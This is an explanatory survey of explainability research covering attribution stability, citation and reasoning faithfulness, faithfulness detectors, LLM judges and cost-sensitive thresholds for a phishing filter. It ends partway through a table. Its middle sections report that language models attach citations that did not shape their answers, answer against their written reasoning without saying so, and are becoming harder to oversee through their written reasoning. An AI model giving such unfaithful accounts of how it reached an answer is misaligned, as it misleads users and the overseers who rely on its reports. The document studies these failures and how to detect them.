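### Encoders and decoders on altered text

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of attribution stability at Workday, a business software company. The researchers compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoders from the Qwen and Llama families. An encoder turns a text into numbers, from which a classifier picks a label. A decoder generates text, so the researchers asked it for a label and recorded the probability of each option.

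For each model, they took 200 texts from each of three datasets: snippets of film reviews, news items and full film reviews. They altered every text in 18 ways, which gave 64,800 cases across all models, and used leave-one-out to rank the words before and after each alteration. The alterations included swapped or missing characters, synonyms, missing or reordered words, and translation into German and back.

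| Model | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, label unchanged | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The encoders' top word changed in nearly half the cases even when the label stayed the same. According to Zhang and colleagues, auditors of personnel and finance systems objected that correcting a typo significantly altered the stated reason for a risk flag.

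Flip rates depend heavily on the type of alteration. Deleting words produced a flip rate of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, while reordering words produced rates of 0.692 and 0.221. Many of these changes do not preserve meaning, and deletion sometimes removes the top word. With synonyms and back-translation, flip rates were about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders. The overall averages imply a rate of about 0.6 for encoders on typos, although the heaviest setting altered one character in five.

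There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. The smallest decoder has at least 56 times as many parameters as either encoder, so size may explain the gap, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also report no accuracy figures, which matters because RoBERTa never changed its label in its 10,800 cases, even with a fifth of the words missing. A very robust classifier might do that, but so would one that gives almost every text the same label. The second kind of classifier would have tiny word scores, and its top word would be close to arbitrary.

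The scoring may also favour very confident decoders. When words tie, the rule picks the leftmost one. If removing any single word leaves the decoder's confidence unchanged, all the words tie at zero, so the rule picks the first word both times and no flip is counted. Looking only at cases with an unchanged label does not rule this out. The published formula also compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. If the software did the same, deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even when the top word stayed the same.

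### The method affects which model looks stable

Zhang and colleagues also tried LIME on 180 of the BERT cases. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. Its flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue from such differences that a stability claim has to name the attribution method, just as a claim of statistical significance has to name the test.

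One study trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. The test covered 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, a late stage of training. For each image, the study compared the attribution maps from before and after fine-tuning, so only the network differed. It used two gradient methods. LayerCAM weights each location in an internal layer separately, while Grad-CAM++ pools gradients across the whole layer.

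| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by mask overlap, InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 looks the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. The choice of metric matters even more. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods when stability is measured by the correlation between the full maps. Researchers should therefore name the metric as well as the method when they make a claim about stability.

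Elangovan and Ting respond to three objections. The first is that one well-chosen method is enough, and they reply that there is no accepted way to match methods to networks. The second is that changing explanations are harmless as long as predictions stay accurate. They answer that doctors and regulators want reasons they can rely on. The third is that the methods measure different things and ought to disagree. They partly accept this, and say it is why a result from one method cannot support a general claim.

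That reply justifies naming the method. It gives less support to their advice to prefer DenseNet201 on the grounds that its IoU hardly changes between the two methods, since two related methods can agree and both be wrong. Fine-tuning also changed the networks, so some of the changes in the maps may accurately reflect that.

### Explanations under data drift

After deployment, the data can change while the model stays fixed. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied this using card transactions, training a fraud detector on the earliest 60% and dividing the rest into four consecutive periods. The detector flags transactions that random splits of the data quickly separate from the others. An attribution method then scores each feature by how much it helped separate the transaction.

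The ranking of features changed little from one period to the next, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.83. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five top-ranked features with typical values from the training data and measured the effect on the detector's score. The average change fell from 3.49% of the score in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative drop of 9.1%. Ozechi concludes that stable rankings can hide a loss of faithfulness.

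The drop could also have occurred because importance spread over more features, which lowered the top five features' share of the total from 18% to 17%. Replacing those five would then have less effect even if the explanations were perfectly accurate.

In a second test, which is easier to interpret, Ozechi applied the original detector's explanations to detectors retrained on newer data. Replacing the features identified in these explanations had 72% to 77% as much effect as replacing those identified in the new detectors' own explanations. The gap did not widen over the four periods. In this test, old explanations remained useful after retraining but were a poor substitute for new ones. The study covers only one dataset, one type of detector and one attribution method.

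### Running the same method again

Some attribution methods give different results for the same model and the same input because they use random samples. LIME is one example, and so is the common form of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this by running each method 50 times per case and estimating the distribution of every feature's score. They compared two distributions p and q with a continuous version of the Jaccard distance:

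$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance apart, usually 0.9. For bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 requires the average scores to differ by about 2.7 standard deviations.

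Suppose "link" averages 0.40, "password" 0.30 and "urgent" 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. "Link" and "password" are 5 standard deviations apart, but "password" and "urgent" are only 1 apart, so k is 2. Second place is still not secure, because "urgent" will often outrank "password". Conti and colleagues also describe a version for groups, which requires every feature in the group to be clearly separate from every feature outside it, so only "link" would pass here.

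They tested the methods on four datasets of tabular records. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. On two datasets, SHAP gave nearly the same scores every time because it used so many samples. More samples reduce random variation but don't show that the scores reflect what the model relied on. Conti and colleagues point out that a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect stability score. A faithful method can get a low one because two features are almost equally important, like "verify" and "password" in the toy email.

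Repeat runs also provide a noise floor for tests with altered inputs. If the top word changes in 8% of repeat runs on the same email, a change in 10% of runs after rewording is weak evidence that the rewording had an effect.

### Testing stability and faithfulness together

Kiourti and colleagues measured the stability and faithfulness of several attribution methods. To measure faithfulness, they blanked out random sets of pixels and checked whether the sets with higher total attributions caused larger drops in the model's score. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method and the least faithful. Integrated Gradients was less stable but more faithful.

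*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two text classifiers. On film-review snippets, RoBERTa's attributions were more similar across texts with the same label than BERT's (0.20 against 0.11 on average). But hiding the five top-ranked words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by only 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.0199 for BERT. This is weaker evidence, because different texts with the same label may need different explanations and both drops are tiny.

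Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that, under certain conditions, averaging an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable without making it less faithful.

Using both tests can help locate a fault. Suppose correcting a typo moves the highlight from "urgent" to "password", while the filter's phishing probability stays at 95%. The tester removes "urgent" from the original email and "password" from the corrected one. If the probability falls sharply both times, both highlights had some basis and the filter itself is sensitive to the typo. If it falls only for "password", the highlight on "urgent" is suspect. When the highlight stays on the same word, removing that word can show whether the filter relies on it or the highlight is consistently wrong.

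Removing one word at a time is not always enough to test an attribution. In the filter that uses the higher of two scores, removing the urgent wording lowers the total only from 5.1 to 5.0, because the link's score then becomes the higher one. Leave-one-out also passes a single-word test automatically, since its scores are the drops that the test measures. Removing several words together is a more demanding test. In the toy email, the leave-one-out scores for "verify" and "password" add up to 12, but removing both words lowers the total by only 6. With Integrated Gradients and an empty baseline, the scores for the two words correctly add up to 6.

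Removing a word can also produce unnatural text that the model has never processed, so a drop in confidence may have little to do with the word's importance. Sarpong and Commey describe a test with a known answer. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a made-up word that appears only in phishing emails, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top. If the method does so before and after harmless edits, its stability is evidence that it can identify what the model relies on, at least for shortcuts of that kind.

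## Tracing a conclusion back to its evidence

Attributions rank the parts of an input, but an employee who asks why filter B blocked an email usually wants something easier to check, such as a source or a list of steps. Inference traceability depends on these records being complete and faithful.

### Citations, written reasoning and action logs

Suppose filter B is now a language model that can look things up and writes a short report on every email it blocks. It leaves three kinds of record:

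| Record | Complete if it includes | Faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A source for every claim | The sources influenced the claims |
| Written reasoning | Every step from the evidence to the conclusion | Those steps determined the conclusion |
| Action log | Every document fetched, every tool used and every result | The logged actions led to the output |

A record of a system's reasoning can be complete without being faithful. Suppose the words "urgent" and "password" in an email from an unknown sender are enough for filter B to treat it as phishing. The filter's instructions require a source, so it looks up the sender's domain, finds that it is two days old, and cites the registration data. The verdict is correct, the data is real and supports it, and the written reasoning has no gap between "new domain" and "phishing". The log even shows the lookup before the verdict, because the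 filter outputs its verdict only at the end. But the filter would have blocked the email whatever the registration data showed.

The employee will notice the problem when filter B blocks a later email. If a supplier of ten years sends an urgent reminder about a password, someone who believed the first report would expect it to arrive, but the filter will block it.

The same thing can happen when a language model answers questions. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model might answer from what it learned in training and then add a source that supports the answer but had no influence on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization and distinguishes citation correctness (whether the source supports the statement) from citation faithfulness (whether the model relied on the source). In its experiment, up to 57%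 of the citations were unfaithful.

Action logs are usually the most reliable of these records, because ordinary software, not the model, writes them. They can expose false reasoning, such as a model's description of a search it never ran. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) cites an earlier project, VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of two search systems did not always match their searches or the results. However, a log can only show that a document reached the model, which may have ignored it.

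### Citation precision and recall

The simplest check on a citation is whether the source exists. *GhostCite* (2026) collected 331,809 citations written by language models and could not verify 50.29% of them. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

If the source exists, the next question is whether it supports the claim. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses two common measures for long answers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Another language model usually decides what counts as support. Suppose filter B's report makes four claims:

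| Claim | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's domain is two days old. | Registration record | Yes |
| The email asks for a password. | The email | Yes |
| | Travel policy | No |
| Our staff never ask for passwords by email. | Security policy | Yes |
| The same email reached three colleagues. | Mail log, which lists two of them | Partly |

Three of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 60%. Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 75%. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, gives half credit for partial support and averages precision within each sentence before averaging over sentences. By that method, the same report's precision is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 75% and its recall is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 87.5%. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both count partial support the same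 way.

If the report contains only the claim about the domain, precision and recall are both 100%, even though the filter had already reached its verdict from the wording. Both measures compare a claim with a document and ignore how the system reached its conclusion. A system that picks its sources last can even have an advantage, since it can look for the passage that best fits a finished sentence. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 rated citations from several strategies on a five-point scale for support and relevance. All the strategies scored well on support, and the one labelled "posthoc" scored best.

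Many systems fail even the easier test of support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied Wikipedia edits), which automatically checked the sources cited by seven language models. Between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, which newer models have since replaced, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole responses are higher partly because a single unsupported statement makes a response count as not fully supported. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, about 76% of four-statement responses would contain at least one unsupported statement.

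### Changing the evidence

An intervention test changes or removes something the system claims to have relied on and checks whether the output changes. For the blocked email, a tester could make these changes one at a time:

| Change | If the verdict depends on the domain's age | If the verdict depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The registration record now gives an age of ten years. | The filter lets the email through. | The filter still blocks it. |
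| The email now has a calm tone and doesn't mention a password. | The filter still blocks it. | The filter lets it through. |

The tester should also make both changes together, as when removing words to test an attribution, because if either reason is enough on its own, changing only one won't change the conclusion. Repeat runs without any change show how much the results vary by chance.

A tester can learn more by changing a source than by removing it. Suppose two models are instructed to answer only when they can cite a passage. One takes its answer from the passage, while the other takes it from training and only checks that a suitable passage exists. If the tester removes the passage, neither model will answer. If the tester changes a date in the passage, the first model will probably repeat the new date, while the second may give the old one or no answer.

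Khan and Bhuyan used a different intervention, based on one by Wallat and colleagues, to test how models choose their citations:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the citation for that sentence has moved to the altered passage.

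In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences on three datasets built from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a dataset of web texts. This version of the test needed no control because the input without the four words is the original input, where the model had not cited that passage for that sentence.

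A second version shows why a control can be essential. The researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, and counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the answer. The model cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and every time without them, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. The added words therefore made citations less common, but without the control, the rates would seem to show widespread post-rationalization.

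Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the result has two possible readings. They have not checked by hand which one fits the cases. The altered passage does contain the four words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. In the Ledger example, though, the cartoon summary did not support the answer before the change, and the model had a much better source, so the new citation is hard to defend as an account of where the answer came from.

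The test also doesn't show whether an answer depends on the passage it cites. A model could answer from memory and then choose a citation by comparing meanings. The four words would not affect its choice, but the citation would still be unfaithful. Another model could take its answer from the right passage and then assign the citation by matching words. The test would catch the bad citation, even though the answer rests on the evidence. To find out whether an answer depends on the cited passage, a tester has to change the relevant facts in that passage.

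### Changing a step in the reasoning

The same idea works for written reasoning. *LIFT* (2025) scores each step by how much the log-probability of the answer falls when that step changes:

$$F(r_i)=\log p(a\mid q,r)-\log p(a\mid q,r^{(i)})$$

Here q is the question, a is the answer, r is the original reasoning, and $r^{(i)}$ is the reasoning with step i changed. If changing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 30%, the step scores about 1.10. If the probability falls only to 88%, the score is 0.02, and the step probably had little effect on the answer. A low score can also mean another step supplies the same information.

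*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the test to agents, systems that take a series of actions. It replaces one step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point, so the later steps can change too. This is closer to what would happen if the agent had produced the contradictory step itself. However, if the later steps vary between runs even without a replacement, the answer may change for unrelated reasons.

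Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, turned interventions on reasoning into a benchmark of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including maths, code, law and reviews of scientific papers. It tests reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model solves a problem normally. A language model acting as judge notes which answer each part of the output favours.
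2. The researchers start the model again with a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the beginning of its reasoning, and the model continues from there. They discard cases in which the model had favoured the same wrong answer by itself.
3. The judge checks both outputs for consistency. The model may change its mind, but it has to identify what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.
4. The researchers check whether the flawed argument changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

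An output counts as faithful only if both runs are consistent and the flawed argument had an effect. A typical failure is a silent correction, in which the reasoning leads to B but the model answers A without explaining why. Silent corrections can raise accuracy, but the reasoning shown to the reader doesn't lead to the answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The most faithful model, Qwen3-32B, passed in 73.3% of cases and the least faithful, Magistral-Small, in 26.1%. The average pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for maths, compared with 70% for legal questions. Larger models were not always more faithful. The larger version of Qwen3 passed more often than the smaller one (73% compared with 42%), but the larger version of gpt-oss passed less often (28% compared with 32%). After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy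 and faithfulness was only 0.09, which was within the margin of error of zero.

The published definition can fail a model for what most people would call good reasoning. If the model points out the flaw in the inserted argument and returns to its original answer, the formula counts the argument as having had no effect, so the output fails. Han and colleagues found that inconsistency caused more failures than a lack of effect, which limits how much this weakness affects the results. Still, the test measures how models respond to a flawed argument that someone else wrote, so the 49.7% should not be read as the share of ordinary answers with false reasoning.

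Both *RFEval* and Khan and Bhuyan's study suggest that training a model to get the right answer does not make its records more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested a base model and three search agents trained from it with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. None of the agents moved its citations significantly less often than the base model, and one did slightly worse on one dataset. However, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches as they normally would. In *RFEval*, Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families and found that adding this kind of reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. A plausible reason is that the reward depends mainly on the final answer, so a model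 is not penalized for citing the wrong passage or silently correcting itself.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two imperfect indirect measures that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

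### Testing the detectors

Running interventions on every answer takes a lot of computation, so researchers also train detectors, programs that estimate whether a piece of reasoning is faithful. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these detectors give consistent verdicts. It created 14,996 pieces of reasoning from 750 problems, using changes such as paraphrasing, reordering the steps or translating between English and Turkish. Most of these changes should not affect whether the reasoning is faithful, and in those cases a detector should give the same verdict before and after.

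Nobody can directly observe whether reasoning is faithful, so the labels are approximate. One way to create an unfaithful example is to plant a decisive hint in the question and select a response whose reasoning never mentions the hint.

The researchers also trained four copies of each detector that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. If two copies disagree about the same reasoning, the disagreement cannot come from a shift in the data. They used this to divide each detector's instability, the share of verdicts that changed when they should not have, into a part due to retraining and a part due to the shift:

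| What the detector uses | Total instability | From retraining | From the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted hints | 0.310 | 0.093 | 0.217 |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.196 |
| The model's internal activity | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| A mix of features for each case | 0.270 | 0.081 | 0.189 |
| Steadiness of the model's attention | 0.282 | 0.232 | 0.050 |
| Changes in internal activity over time (SIFT, the team's own detector) | 0.102 | 0.028 | 0.074 |

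For the detector that uses attention (how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text), retraining accounts for 0.232 of the total of 0.282, or 82%. A tester who saw only the total would blame the shift for a problem that was mostly there already. For the other five detectors, Mohammad and colleagues' own figures show that the shift accounts for about 70% or more. This contradicts their conclusion that random variation causes over 80% of detector instability in general.

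The division may also be unreliable. For four of the detectors, the part due to retraining is exactly 30% of the total, which would be unlikely if the researchers had measured each one separately. The combined score of 0.72 that they report for SIFT is also inconsistent with their formula, which multiplies the score by the share of cases a detector judges. SIFT judged only 49% of cases, so its combined score could not have been above 0.49.

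The detectors also became less accurate on unfamiliar data. The one that uses responses to edited reasoning ranked a faithful example above an unfaithful one 85% of the time on familiar data, but only 57% of the time in another language. Random guessing would score 50%. SIFT fell from 75% to 65%. Before using such a detector, a company would need to test it on its own models and languages, and train several copies to see how often their results differ.

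Mohammad and colleagues prove a limit that more training cannot remove. If a faithful system and an unfaithful one respond identically to every intervention in a test, a detector that uses only those responses must give both the same score. This applies to the two models that decline when the tester removes the passage. Telling them apart requires a different intervention, such as changing the date, or information about what happens inside the models.

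### Same verdict, different reasons

Companies also use language models as judges to check whether another system has followed its instructions. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) studied whether such judges give the same reasons each time. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements from invented employee profiles, and the same four models judged all 320 texts. Each judge assessed each text 90 times, answering yes or no to a list of questions and justifying every answer. This produced 115,200 assessments, all at temperature 0.

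On average, repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. A program compared the reasons by extracting the key part of each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouping the nearly identical ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. It is calculated the same way as PC@k, but using reasons from repeated runs instead of answers to paraphrases.

| Question for the judge | Reasoning stability |
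|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review have a constructive tone? | 71% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. Both are below 200, so the verdict stays the same, but at least one count is wrong. An auditor who read only one report would see a precise number and have no reason to doubt it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, including word counts, and keeping language models for questions such as tone.

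Low stability is less worrying for the subjective questions, because a career statement may contain several action-oriented words. A judge that quotes "transform" in one run and "lead" in another could be right both times. Like PC@k, the stability score has a minimum that depends on the number of runs, and the word-count question scored 33% over five runs but 19% over all 90.

A judge can give the same reason in every run even if that reason did not determine its verdict. For example, it might approve a review because of its length but quote the same two project examples each time. Shergadwala measured whether the verdicts and reasons were repeatable, not whether they were correct or whether the reasons determined the verdicts. Testing whether the reasons determined the verdicts would require deleting one of the quoted examples and checking whether the judge still approved the review.

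### When the document does not contain the answer

All these tests assume that the system had the evidence. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, found that this was not always true in a benchmark he had built. It has 470 questions about venture-financing documents, such as what share of a company an investor owns. A person read each whole document and recorded the answer with a supporting quotation, but the models received only an excerpt.

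The audit checked whether each quotation appeared in the source document and in the excerpt. It flagged 36 questions, which fall into three groups:

| Problem | Questions | Share of cases in which answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is missing from the excerpt. | 17 | 33.8% |
| The excerpt has all the numbers, but the answer requires a calculation. | 17 | 18.6% |
| Nobody could trace the recorded answer to a document, although the excerpt is sufficient. | 2 | 12.5% |
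| No problem found | 427 | 8.7% |

Alam excluded another seven questions because they had more than one reasonable answer. Each case is one question put 20 times to one of 12 model set-ups. In 25.5% of the cases for the 36 flagged questions, the 20 answers were not all the same.

When the excerpt lacks the evidence for the recorded answer, a model that gives that answer must have remembered it, guessed it or inferred it from something else, and no citation to the excerpt can properly support it. The model should respond that the excerpt doesn't contain the answer, but an accuracy score would mark that response wrong and a lucky guess right.

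A citation test needs to allow for answers that require a calculation. If an excerpt shows that an investor holds 2 million of 10 million shares, a model can cite both numbers and show that the answer is 20%. A program that searches the excerpt for "20%" would mark this answer as unsupported, even though a reader could check every step.

Alam's follow-up test does not establish that missing evidence made the answers vary. He predicted that answers would become much steadier if he replaced the excerpts with new ones of the same length that contained the evidence. On the ten questions where he could do this, the share of cases with varying answers fell by only 5.8 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The flagged questions were also harder and mostly numerical, which may explain some of the variation.

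The repair is still necessary for a test of traceability, because without it a model can match the answer key only by giving an answer that the excerpt doesn't support. The audit could not check the quotations for 49 of the 470 questions, so it may have missed other such cases.

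## The cost of misclassification

An answer that people can trace to its evidence may still be wrong, and some wrong answers do much more damage than others. To include that damage in a score, a company has to assign a number to the harm each kind of error does.

### Pricing the two filters

The company can set these numbers out in a cost matrix. Suppose the unit is the trouble caused by one false alarm, and a missed attack is 20 times as bad:

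| | The email is phishing | The email is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks it | 0 | 1 |
| The filter lets it through | 20 | 0 |

Filters A and B both had 95% accuracy on 1,000 emails, of which 100 were phishing. Their costs are far apart:

| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 × 20 = 800 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 810 |
| Filter B | 10 × 20 = 200 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 240 |
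| Let everything through | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 900 × 1 = 900 | 900 |

Filter A is only 10% cheaper than blocking every email.

The entries in a cost matrix need to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how easy it is to get this wrong, using a well-known German dataset on bank loans. In its matrix, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should cost the same. Measured from the bank's position before the decision, a refusal costs 0, a default costs 5 and a repaid loan costs −1.

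The published matrix mistakenly adds 1 for every good applicant. When all systems are tested on the same applicants, this raises each system's total cost by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The mistake matters when comparing total costs across different groups of applicants or treating the total as the bank's actual loss.

### When to block an email

The same matrix can guide individual decisions. Elkan's rule is to choose the class i with the lowest expected cost:

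$$L(x,i)=\sum_j P(j\mid x)\,C(i,j)$$

Here $P(j\mid x)$ is the probability that case x belongs to class j, and $C(i,j)$ is the cost of choosing i when the truth is j. For an email with probability p of being phishing, a false alarm cost $c_{FP}$ and a miss cost $c_{FN}$, there are two options:

- Blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$.
- Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$.

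Blocking is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,c_{FP}\le p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to:

$$p\ge\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

With costs of 1 and 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. An email with a 6% chance of being phishing would cost 1.2 on average if the filter let it through and 0.94 if the filter blocked it. The filter should therefore block it, even though the email is probably legitimate. If correct decisions also have a cost, the formula still works as long as each c is the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one.

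Many systems use a threshold of 0.5 by default. Santillana (2026) points out in *VX-One*, a study of network-attack detection, that this amounts to treating a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.091.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule assumes that p is correct. Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 emails into three groups, in which 70%, 20% and 1.25% of the messages are phishing:

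| Group | Emails | Attacks | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Doubtful | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 10 | 790 |

With correct probabilities and a threshold of 0.048, the filter blocks the first two groups. It misses 10 attacks and raises 110 false alarms, at a cost of 310. A threshold of 0.5 would raise accuracy from 88% to 94% but also raise the cost to 630.

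Now suppose the filter keeps the 0.048 threshold but gets one group's probability wrong:

| Stated probabilities | Average error in the probabilities | Groups blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 1.25% (correct) | 0 | Suspicious, doubtful | 310 |
| 99%, 20%, 1.25% | 2.9 points | Suspicious, doubtful | 310 |
| 70%, 3%, 1.25% | 1.7 points | Suspicious | 630 |
| 70%, 20%, 5% | 3.0 points | All | 900 |

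The filter would have blocked the suspicious emails anyway, so overstating their risk by 29 points does not change the cost. Overstating the risk of the ordinary emails by less than 4 points nearly triples it. An average measure such as expected calibration error (ECE) would be about the same for both faults. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system that makes decisions at one threshold only needs its probabilities to fall on the correct side of that threshold.

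A model can rank cases correctly and still give probabilities that lead to bad decisions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by ten. The patients stay in the same order, but someone with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and turn down a biopsy. Shifts in the data can cause errors of this size. When Santillana tested attack detectors on traffic from later days, their expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.40, although they could still partly tell attacks from normal traffic.

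### When to ask a person

A filter can also refer an email to staff instead of classifying it. Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting cases in this way in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version. Under that version, the system should abstain when even its best decision has a higher expected cost than a review.

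Suppose a review costs 0.5 and the reviewer is always right:

| Option | Expected cost | If p = 1% | If p = 20% | If p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 20p | **0.2** | 4 | 14 |
| Block it | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.8 | **0.3** |
| Review it | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 |

With a review fee r, a review is cheaper than letting the email through when $r<p\,c_{FN}$, and cheaper than blocking it when $r<(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. The filter should therefore pass the email on when:

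$$\frac{r}{c_{FN}}<p<1-\frac{r}{c_{FP}}$$

In the example, this covers emails with a probability between 2.5% and 50%. In the three-group example, having staff review the 100 doubtful emails would cost 50, compared with 80 if the filter blocked them, so the total would fall from 310 to 280. If a review costs more than 20/21, or about 0.95, no email is worth reviewing.

If both kinds of error cost 1, the rule reduces to the simpler one in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), where a case is passed on when p lies between the fee r and 1 − r. With a fee of 0.2, that range is 20% to 80%. Using this symmetrical range when a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm would be a serious mistake, because an email with a 15% chance of being phishing would go straight through at an expected cost of 3.

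Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss one attack in ten, reviewing an email costs 0.5 + 2p, and the range worth reviewing shrinks to between 2.8% and 16.7%. Above 16.7%, blocking an email costs less than reviewing it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

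### Comparing systems across many costs

A company may want to know how far its choice of filter depends on the figure of 20. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, provide a way to see this on a single graph. They divide a system's expected cost by the cost of getting every case wrong:

$$\text{Normalised cost}=FN\times PC+FP\times(1-PC)$$

$$PC=\frac{\pi\,c_{FN}}{\pi\,c_{FN}+(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}}$$

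FN is the share of attacks the filter misses, FP is the share of legitimate emails it blocks, and π is the base rate, the share of all mail that is phishing. PC combines the base rate and the costs into one number between 0 and 1. Each filter is a straight line on the graph. Filter A's line rises from 1.1% to 40% and B's from 4.4% to 10%, and they cross where PC is 0.1. With a base rate of 10%, the graph gives these results:

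| Cost of a missed attack, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.17 | Let everything through |
| 0.17 to 1 | Filter A |
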